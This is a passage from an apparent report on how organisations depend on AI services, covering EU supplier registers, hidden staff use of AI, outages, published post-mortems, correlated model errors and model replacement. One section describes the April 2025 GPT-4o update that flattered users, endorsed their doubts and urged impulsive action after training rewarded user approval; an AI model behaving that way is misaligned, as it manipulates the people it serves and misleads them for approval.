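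Supervisors can also combine the registers to see how many firms share a supplier, which no single bank could work out. In 2025 they used the registers to designate 19 critical technology suppliers (Finance Magnates, *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*). The 19 include cloud, data and telecoms companies, but none whose main business is making AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators suggested on 2 December that specialist AI companies could eventually join them.

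The register can still fail to show that a firm depends on an AI model. The official template has 19 categories of service, such as data analysis and software as a service, but none for AI. A bank that rents customer-service software enters the seller's name and "software as a service", but need not record that the product contains a model, let alone which one. If a serious fault were found in a particular language model, supervisors could search for firms that had a contract with its provider, but they would have no reliable way to find firms that use the same model through other software.

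The register also covers some of the suppliers' own suppliers. For a critical function, a firm must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. A bank whose fraud-detection software calls an outside model should therefore list the model's provider, if the software company has disclosed it. For other functions, the bank need list only its direct supplier. The bank itself decides which functions are critical, and its decision may become outdated if staff gradually come to depend on a tool, as they did in the imagined department.

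The early registers also contained errors. In a voluntary trial in 2024, supervisors ran 116 automatic checks on nearly 1,000 registers, and only 6.5% passed them all. Half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the errors were probably minor. But checks like these find empty fields and invalid codes, and can't detect a supplier that is missing because the bank has never heard of it.

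Incident reports could help reveal dependencies that the registers miss. According to the law firm Pillsbury, almost a third of the major incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025 originated with third parties, and supervisors intend to analyse such incidents together with the registers. If a bank reported a failure at a company missing from its register, supervisors would discover a hidden dependency, but only after it had caused an incident.

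| Where the model is | British survey | US federal inventory | EU financial register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that the organisation built around a provider's model | Included, perhaps as "internal" | Included, unless it has a national security use | Provider included, without a category for AI |
| A feature of a product it bought | Included if the firm knows about it | Often exempt or described only briefly | Seller included, the model's provider only for critical functions |
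| Work by a supplier's staff | Unlikely to appear | Unlikely to appear | Unlikely to appear |
| An employee's personal account | Unlikely to appear | Unlikely to appear | No entry, because the firm has no contract |

A small experiment suggests that hidden AI use by a supplier's staff can be common. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 people through an online marketplace to summarise medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. A client who paid for human summaries would have received many written by a model, and no contract or invoice would have shown it. Because the sample was tiny and the task was easy to hand to a model, the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

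### Use that employers have not approved

Many of the figures on unapproved AI use come from companies that sell software to detect it, and these companies often don't explain how they got them. Three academic studies are more reliable, but all date from 2025 or earlier, and use has grown since.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. Where employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Many people therefore start using AI without their employer making any decision that a register could record. The 47% doesn't measure rule-breaking, since employers that don't encourage chatbots may not have banned them.

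In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. Almost half said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. People tend to under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble, so the true shares may be higher.

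Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners and found that a fifth had used generative AI in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. The doctors belonged to an online professional network and were not a random sample, but their answers show that a model can influence a medical decision without the patient, or perhaps the practice, knowing.

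A single doctor who loses access to a chatbot can presumably go back to working without it. The dependence becomes more serious if managers see that staff have become faster and raise workloads without knowing the cause. The provider has no contract with the organisation, so nobody would warn it that the model was about to change. If the model got worse, managers would see only that work had slowed or mistakes had increased.

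### Fallbacks and unknown dependencies

No survey with published methods appears to have measured how many organisations have tested a fallback for an AI model. The EU's registers come closest, but they record whether an exit plan exists, and a bank can write a plan without ever trying it. A useful survey would record when staff last did the work without the model, for how long, and how much they completed.

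Evidence about related risks gives little reason to expect that many businesses have prepared for a supplier losing access to an AI model. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* found that, in a random sample of businesses, 14% had reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers and 7% had looked at their wider supply chain. Most of these businesses were small, and many may have had little to lose. Still, a business that has never asked who its suppliers depend on is unlikely to have prepared for such a loss.

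People can't report a dependency they don't know about, so surveys and registers probably undercount dependence on AI. Surveying more firms would not fix this, because many firms can be unaware that they depend on the same model. Counts of AI systems can also be too high, because some organisations label ordinary software as AI, as Homeland Security did.

Two independent searches can be used to estimate roughly how many AI products both have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a council searches its purchasing records and finds 40 products that contain AI models. A second team, without seeing that list, examines the council's network traffic and finds 30, of which 15 are also on the first list. The purchasing search found half of the second team's products. If it also found half of all the products, there are about 80 in total. The two searches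 together found 55, so about 25 are still unknown.

The estimate assumes that a product missed by one search is no more likely than others to be missed by the other. This is probably untrue of products with embedded models. If a software company adds a model to a product the council bought years ago, the model will not appear in the purchasing records. If the model runs in the company's own data centre, the council's network traffic may barely change. The true total would then be higher than 80, and the models missing from both lists would tend to be the most deeply embedded.

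## What outages and unnoticed faults in AI services show

A failure can reveal a dependency that surveys and registers have missed, but only if somebody notices the failure. Complaints and status pages record outages, but most of what outsiders know about silent faults comes from the post-mortems that some companies publish.

### What complaints measure

Downdetector is a website where people report trouble with online services. The company behind it, Ookla, analysed American complaints from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and counted a day as markedly disrupted if complaints about a service exceeded ten times its daily median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 across ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini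 for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

This doesn't mean that AI services became eight times less reliable, because the number of complaints depends on how many people use a service, how many of them a fault reaches, and how many of those care enough to report it. Comparing each service with its own median removes some of the effect of size, but only if the median keeps up with growth. Suppose complaints on ordinary days rise steadily from almost none to 1,000. The median for the whole period is 500, so the threshold is 5,000. To count as a disruption, an outage would have to multiply complaints by 100 on an early day with 50 ordinary complaints, but only by five at the end of the period. The number of disrupted days would therefore rise even if outages stayed as common and severe.

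Claude's figures look a little like this. It drew almost no complaints in early 2025, and steady complaints began only in mid-July, as more people adopted it. In early 2026 it passed the threshold on 39 days out of 90, which would be odd if the median came from those same busy months. The service probably got worse too, since Ookla found that the bad days clustered around surges in demand, new models and unstable periods. But complaints alone can't separate worse service from growth in the number of people who rely on it for work.

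Copilot shows the effect of dependence most clearly, because people complain about it far less at weekends. Its servers presumably fail on Saturdays too, but fewer people need them then. The best sign of a real change in reliability is ChatGPT's median, which fell from 2,157 complaints a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although its user base was growing. (Some users may simply have stopped bothering to report small faults.)

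The largest spike in complaints came on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services drew more than 315,000, about as many as Claude drew in the whole first quarter of 2026. This somewhat supports Grogan's view that the cloud is the more serious dependency, though Amazon's cloud also runs many services unrelated to AI.

Companies' own status pages are no more consistent. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report December 2025*, from a firm that sells outage monitoring, counted 20 incidents at Anthropic that month, totaling about 184 hours, and 22 at OpenAI, totaling about 183. It counted none for Gemini or xAI, the maker of Grok. A company that posts every small rise in errors will look worse than one that posts nothing. Public incident databases can rely on even less evidence. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) is based on just over 250 complaints, about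 a fifth of the number made about ChatGPT in the United States on an ordinary day that April.

### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. The start times for Claude and Grok below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

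| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Other products that failed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | Programming interface, Claude Code, Cowork | Infrastructure issues |
| Grok | 13:30 | Mobile apps, programming interface | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | Codex | "A routing error" |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all back by 17:07. Grok was down longest, for three hours and 37 minutes. Its owner, by then called SpaceXAI, gave the most specific explanation, which fits what customers saw. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages* reports that Grok's American API failed while the European one kept working.

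SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were evidently running something on its machines. If Anthropic or OpenAI was one of them, a single failure could have hit two of the three services. But none of the companies has linked the outages, and CircleID notes that the status records don't establish a shared cloud or network failure. The phrase "infrastructure issues" is too vague to identify a cause. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a bug in the code that generated a file for detecting bots, and a similar account from each company would probably show whether the outages were linked.

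The outages could also be connected without a shared fault. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*, ChatGPT's rivals became busier when it failed in June 2026. On 3 September, ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's and Grok's, so people leaving those services might have overloaded it, as AT&T's customers overloaded its competitors in 1990. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a surge, although extra traffic can expose a routing error.

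The three outages may also have coincided by chance. By IsDown's count, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an incident open for about a quarter of December 2025. If the incidents were independent, both companies would have had one open at the same time for about 6% of the month, or 45 hours. Most of these incidents were minor, so the calculation shows only that overlap is normal. Three large outages that begin within 80 minutes of one another are much rarer, and nobody has published the figures needed to say how rare.

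Even the number of affected services is uncertain. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written summary, includes Gemini and reports that the companies confirmed the disruptions. Gemini users reported problems, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage when Ticong wrote the next day.

Whatever the cause, a team that had planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT or Grok could use neither for 93 minutes that morning. Duke University's IT office tracked the outage for staff and students. Its notice, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), referred to "other applications and services that rely on OpenAI models" and asked anyone whose service was still not working to get in touch. Such reports can reveal dependencies that an IT office hasn't listed, but a silent fault seldom reveals them.

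### Tests that checked the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, developers score a model's answers on several measures and adjust the model to produce more answers that score well. OpenAI had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this measure, together with other changes that each looked beneficial alone, weakened the measure that had been limiting flattery. This is a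 fairly clear example of what Sculley and colleagues meant by "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Their approval was poor evidence, though, because people are likely to favour a model that flatters them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, so no test result backed up their concern, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring showed that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

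Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic and also hosts AI models, had a simpler gap in its tests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) concerns an open-weight model that many customers shared. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results in memory so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each word of its answer. The servers reuse this memory for one customer after another, writing new data over the old without wiping it first.

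*GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how this went wrong. Cloudflare had configured the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory for reading them had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the mismatch and assumed that SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model, would reject anything longer. SGLang did mark these requests as rejected and replaced each prompt with a one-token placeholder, but it kept processing them. One group of machines wrote a single page of memory for the placeholder, and another group read every page reserved for the full prompt. The other pages still held earlier customers' data, and the model generated a fluent answer from them.

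Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 responses contained data from other customers' requests. Before the launch, Cloudflare had tested the speed and flow of the output and the status codes, the numbers a server returns to indicate success or failure, but not whether the answers were right. The leaking responses carried the code for success, much as FirstEnergy's diagnostics in 2003 listed the stalled alarm program as running.

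Another SGLang user had already reported the same bug on 6 July, but as a source of nonsense rather than a leak. Cloudflare learned of the leak from an outside security researcher, Gadi Evron, who reported it late on 8 September. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC and restored a corrected version at 19:40.

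The public record of that day is misleading. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) preserves the status notice, which classed the incident as minor and mentioned only errors when people tried to use the model. The incident lasted nearly six hours, about as long as the model was withdrawn, so the errors customers saw came mostly from the repair. The fault had lasted 13 days without any notice, and Cloudflare didn't describe it publicly until 26 October. By then the SGLang developers had released a corrected version, so the delay may have protected other companies that ran the same software. But it also meant that customers who relied on the status page had no reason to check what they had received.

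### Complaints that looked like noise

Anthropic's faults of summer 2025 lasted longer, even though people complained almost from the start. From 5 August, the company sent a small share of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Another bug affected some requests to three models from 26 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). There were three bugs in all, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists odd characters, broken code and poorly chosen wording among their effects. A customer might have seen none, one or several of these problems.

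Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first complaints about worse answers to early August. The company could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and began to investigate only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Its tests had not detected the decline in quality. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, so they could not easily look for examples of bad answers. Such rules make unnoticed faults harder to find, though few customers would want Anthropic to drop them.

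The scale of the misrouting helps explain the delay. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16% in the worst hour, after a change on 29 August, according to Learn Anthropic's copy of the post-mortem (2025). Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Detecting it would take more than 60,000 questions. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points, and even the smaller test would probably show it.

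Users can encounter such a fault well before it shows up in an average. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong kind of server, someone who makes 50 requests has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one request misrouted. Many people could therefore accurately report a fault that the company's tests could not find.

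Much the same thing happened the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users who reported very different symptoms, depending on when and how they used the tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model did before it answered, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
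- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen at every later step, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model write worse code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, helped hide it from the engineers. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. The instruction about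 length had also passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop.

All three changes were in the software around the model, and customers who called the model directly through its API were unaffected. Someone who audited only the model would have found nothing wrong. Neumann and Singh warned of this gap in their workplace chatbot example.

### Detection time and repair time

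| Fault | Began | First complaints | Company recognised the fault | Repair finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | About 29 April |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Between late August and 4 September | 18 September |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | By 7 April | 7 April |
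| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Mixed with earlier complaints | By 10 April | 10 April |
| Claude Code's limit on length | 16 April 2026 | Mixed with earlier complaints | By 20 April | 20 April |
| Cloudflare's leak | 27 August 2026 | 8 September | 9 September | 9 September |

A company that runs a model on its own servers should be able to correct it for everyone at once, which would leave detection as the slow part. Cloudflare's leak fits this best, since it went unreported for 12 days and the company then stopped it in less than a day. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the lost reasoning, but it withdrew the limit on length as soon as a test showed the damage the limit was doing. The two stages were closer in length with GPT-4o, where OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and two to finish the rollback.

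However, "detection" is an imprecise word for what took so long. In August 2025, customers noticed the decline within days, but about three weeks passed before Anthropic began to investigate. It still had to establish that the complaints described a real fault and were not the grumbling that any popular product attracts. When Anthropic lowered the reasoning default, it knew exactly what it had changed and had told users in the program, but it took 34 days to accept that the change was a mistake. Users could restore the old setting in the meantime, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the choice more prominent.

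Some repairs were also slow. Anthropic had a fix for the misrouting on 4 September 2025 but did not have it on every platform until 18 September. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and customers also buy it through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so its hosting is less centralized than it looks. The status notice of 9 September already described the fix as rolled out, so a customer who read it and was still getting poor answers might well have looked for the fault in their own software.

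SGLang has no central host, so everyone who runs it has to learn of a fix and install it. Cloudflare repaired its own service on 9 September 2026, but the version it recommends to others came out on 19 October. Cornelißen reports that SGLang's developers also found a family of related faults in standard set-ups going back to early 2025, and that older branches of the software will not get the corrections. Users of those branches therefore have no clear date by which the faults will be fixed.

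These rollbacks were easier than many would be. Each faulty version was at most a few weeks old, like AT&T's switching software in 1990, so customers had built little around it, and the previous version was still available and acceptable. OpenAI asked more of its users when it later removed GPT-4o altogether. A rollback changes only future answers. Programmers keep the code that a faulty model wrote for them, and a customer who received somebody else's data still has it. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen found any statement in Cloudflare's account that it had told the customers whose data leaked.

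Six faults at three companies are a small sample, and the companies chose which faults to write about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare deserve some credit for publishing post-mortems at all, and firms that publish none may still have faults. The selection also skews the detection and repair times. Companies seldom publish a long account of a fault they found themselves and fixed the same afternoon, so the sample leaves out some quick detections. It also leaves out the slowest ones, because a company can't write about a fault it hasn't noticed. Faults that a company knows about but can't repair are probably missing too, which would make repair look faster than it is.

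Detection may improve as the tools do. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. In all six cases, though, discovery depended at least partly on people outside the company who read the model's answers closely enough to object. Most of them were programmers or people talking to a chatbot. When the answers go to another program, there are no such readers to complain. Faults can also persist despite complaints, as customers had been complaining about the longest-lived fault in this sample since its first week.

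## What controlled tests show about changing or removing a model

Unlike a company's post-mortem, an experiment lets researchers choose what to change and count every answer that gets better or worse, including those nobody would have complained about. But experiments are usually somewhat less realistic, because most use small models, public question sets or invented tasks.

### Whether different models fail together

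An organisation that keeps a second model in reserve, or uses one model to check another, assumes that the two make different mistakes. Models from different companies are less alike than AT&T's 114 switches, which all ran the same software, but they learn from much of the same text.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a theory of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet produce worse results overall than independent evaluators who are each less reliable.

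In a small hiring example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to an employer, and chance decides which firm picks first. A human recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts the best one last. An algorithm makes that mistake 10% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, both overlook the best candidate 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the two hires are together worth 10.6 on average. If both use the algorithm, they overlook the best candidate 10% of the time, and the average falls to 10. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. When its rival uses the algorithm, a firm that does the same gains 0.9 if it picks first and loses 0.8 if it picks second, so it comes out slightly ahead on average.

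The theory matters in practice only if real models share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. These figures don't measure how often both models fail.

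Models from the same company or built on the same design agreed more. But accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer might have gained almost no diversity by buying both.

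Two models can make the same error without sharing a flaw, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Any measurement of monoculture therefore depends on what the researchers count as independence, and on which models and questions they include.

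The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because neither could predict anything.

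A backup model helps less the more its errors correlate with those of the main model. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, both are wrong on 1% + 9% × *r*.

| Correlation between errors | Cases where both models fail | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
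| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |

A program that raises an alarm when the two models' answers differ will miss an error only if both give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent and the three wrong options are equally likely, that happens in about 0.33% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5 and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, it happens in 3.3%, ten times as many. The second model is still worth having because it exposes two-thirds of the first one's errors, but an organisation that assumed independence would badly overestimate its protection.

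Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model's work accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Adding more copies of one model helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, they were right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time.

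Correlated errors matter less for a fallback model that an organisation uses only during an outage. The fallback has to be available and about as good as the first model, and it can make the same mistakes without leaving anyone worse off than before. But if the organisation is withdrawing a model because of a fault, it needs to test the replacement for the same fault.

Researchers also disagree about how much monoculture harms the people algorithms judge. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. But 20 perfect judges would all have picked the same quarter and rejected the other 75%, so being rejected everywhere doesn't prove that an applicant was misjudged. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in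 *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion. Raghavan, who helped found the theory, now considers monoculture less of a problem than its critics suppose.

### What an update breaks

The best-known early test of a changing model, done in 2023, compared GPT-4's March and June versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. One reason was that the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran the output directly would have failed.

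Researchers now usually count *negative flips*, the cases that an old model got right and its successor gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured them for five updates of small open-weight models. Each model answered 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The last column below is calculated from the change in total score.

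| Update | Right before | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1,245 | 365 | 428 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 951 | 277 | 259 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 826 | 234 | 288 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 999 | 274 | 520 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 880 | 217 | 643 |

Qwen's score rose by only two percentage points in the first of these updates, but almost 800 of its 3,000 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A customer who depended on some of the 365 answers that became wrong would have found the new model worse, and the average score would not have shown this.

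These rates are probably far higher than a business would see with a leading model on a routine task. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best of the old versions got only 42% of the questions right. The old model had given many of the lost answers with low confidence. Qwen2.5 already did well on school arithmetic, and the update to Qwen3 lost only 31 of its 1,196 correct answers.

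The same model update can have opposite effects for two customers who use different prompts (the instructions to the model). In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the grades with those of human assessors. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under a simple prompt, exact agreement with the humans fell from 56% to 36% on one set of passages and from 60% to 39% on another. Under a second prompt, which splits the judgement into a list of smaller questions, the same update raised agreement slightly.

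Under the simple prompt, 28% of all grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as 28% of the grades that had been right, but its accuracy figures fit only a share of all grades. This means the new model got wrong nearly half of the grades the old one had got right. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong. Some of that may be noise, because Yu and colleagues checked that repeated runs gave the same overall scores, but individual grades could still have changed between runs.

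In tests, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong. Switching back did the same to 21.8%, because the newer model had been right more often. A deployer that rolls back to avoid one fault may therefore lose many improvements its users have come to expect.

### Moving prompts to another model

Deployers often put a lot of effort into their prompts, so replacing a model would take a lot of work if they had to rewrite every prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found the best prompt for one model is often not the best for another, even within the same family. But a prompt that is no longer the best can still work. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) transferred prompts tuned for one model to another, across 11 models, and tested them on 400 questions. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with the receiving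 model's ordinary prompt.

Very short prompts are riskier when the model changes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that one model needed. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. A longer prompt made for the same Qwen model scored 93% on them.

The most realistic test comes from Verint, which sells customer-service software and has to replace the models in its products about once a year. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's search for a successor to Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint ruled out two of OpenAI's open-weight models early because they couldn't reliably produce the format the rest of the software needed. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until Verint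 added examples to its prompt. Of the nine remaining models, six gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets, with the old prompt otherwise unchanged. When Verint tried to adapt the prompt to one of them, by hand and with automatic tools, it got no clear improvement.

Verint's experience suggests that replacing a model can be fairly easy for a company that knows what its product must do and has tests for it. But Verint's own test set had only 51 questions, and the company compared average scores, which can hide negative flips. It was also replacing an old, small model with newer ones. Even so, it needed two successors, because Qwen3-32B couldn't process files and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite wasn't available in every region.

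Keeping a prompt that still works may also forfeit part of the improvement from a new model. In an experiment with image generators, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that nearly half of the gain from a better model came from people changing how they wrote their prompts. When software rewrote the prompts without users' knowledge, the benefit of the better model shrank by 58%. An embedded model has no user to adapt its instructions, so a deployer that leaves them unchanged may see much less improvement than the provider advertises.

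### What a new model inherits

Replacing a model is harder when the new one must use records the old one left. AI agents often keep notes on past work because rereading the full history each time would be slow and expensive. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small models 48 invented histories, had each model write notes on them, and then asked 160 questions about each history.

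A Qwen model answered 47% of the questions correctly with its own notes but only 34% with a Llama model's notes, because Llama had left out more of the facts. Llama scored ten percentage points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. The average change was therefore close to zero, which hid the drop in Qwen's score, and the planned test found no overall loss. When the models instead recorded facts in a fixed format, changing the model made almost no difference, although Goyal and Ray had designed that format to suit the task.

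The researchers also tried to repair the notes by rewriting them. Without the original history, this never restored the new model to 90% of its normal performance. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of room before it could finish. An organisation that deletes its source records to save space or protect privacy may therefore make its next change of model harder.

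A new model can pick up its predecessor's bad habits as well as its bad notes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through linked tasks such as planning a trip or buying several compatible products. The new models tended to copy the reasoning and search habits in the history they received. A strong Qwen model that took over from a weak one completed 24% of the remaining tasks on average. When it received a summary instead of the full history, it completed 30%, still less than if it had done all the work itself. When a weak model took over from a strong one, it benefited from the strong model's example, so receiving only a summary made it do worse.

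A model's fault may therefore still affect its successor's work after the model is replaced. The effect isn't always large. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) swapped three models within an agent that had to follow set rules, and the agent's compliance rate changed by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### Ways to limit the damage

A provider can train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists the main methods, including combining several models and *distillation*, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. Some researchers set a limit on negative flips and train the model to stay within it. But most of these methods require the ability to train the model, and a model that imitates its predecessor may keep some of its mistakes.

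A deployer has fewer options, but it could keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of requests in three of their tests. It recovered 27% to 31% of the lost answers but gave up some correct answers from the new model. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one test, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The method also stops working when the provider retires the old model.

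Chishti and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution: before accepting an update, a deployer should test for each kind of failure that would hurt it, such as invalid output or insecure code, and refuse the update if any category falls below a set standard. They tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, while tasks that required a strict format often broke. One function passed its tests one day and failed the next. They suspected a hidden change at Anthropic, but with so few runs, the cause could equally have been ordinary variation in the model's answers.

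### Whether people can take over again

When no other model can replace the one removed, people have to do the work themselves again, and they may have lost some of the skill. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

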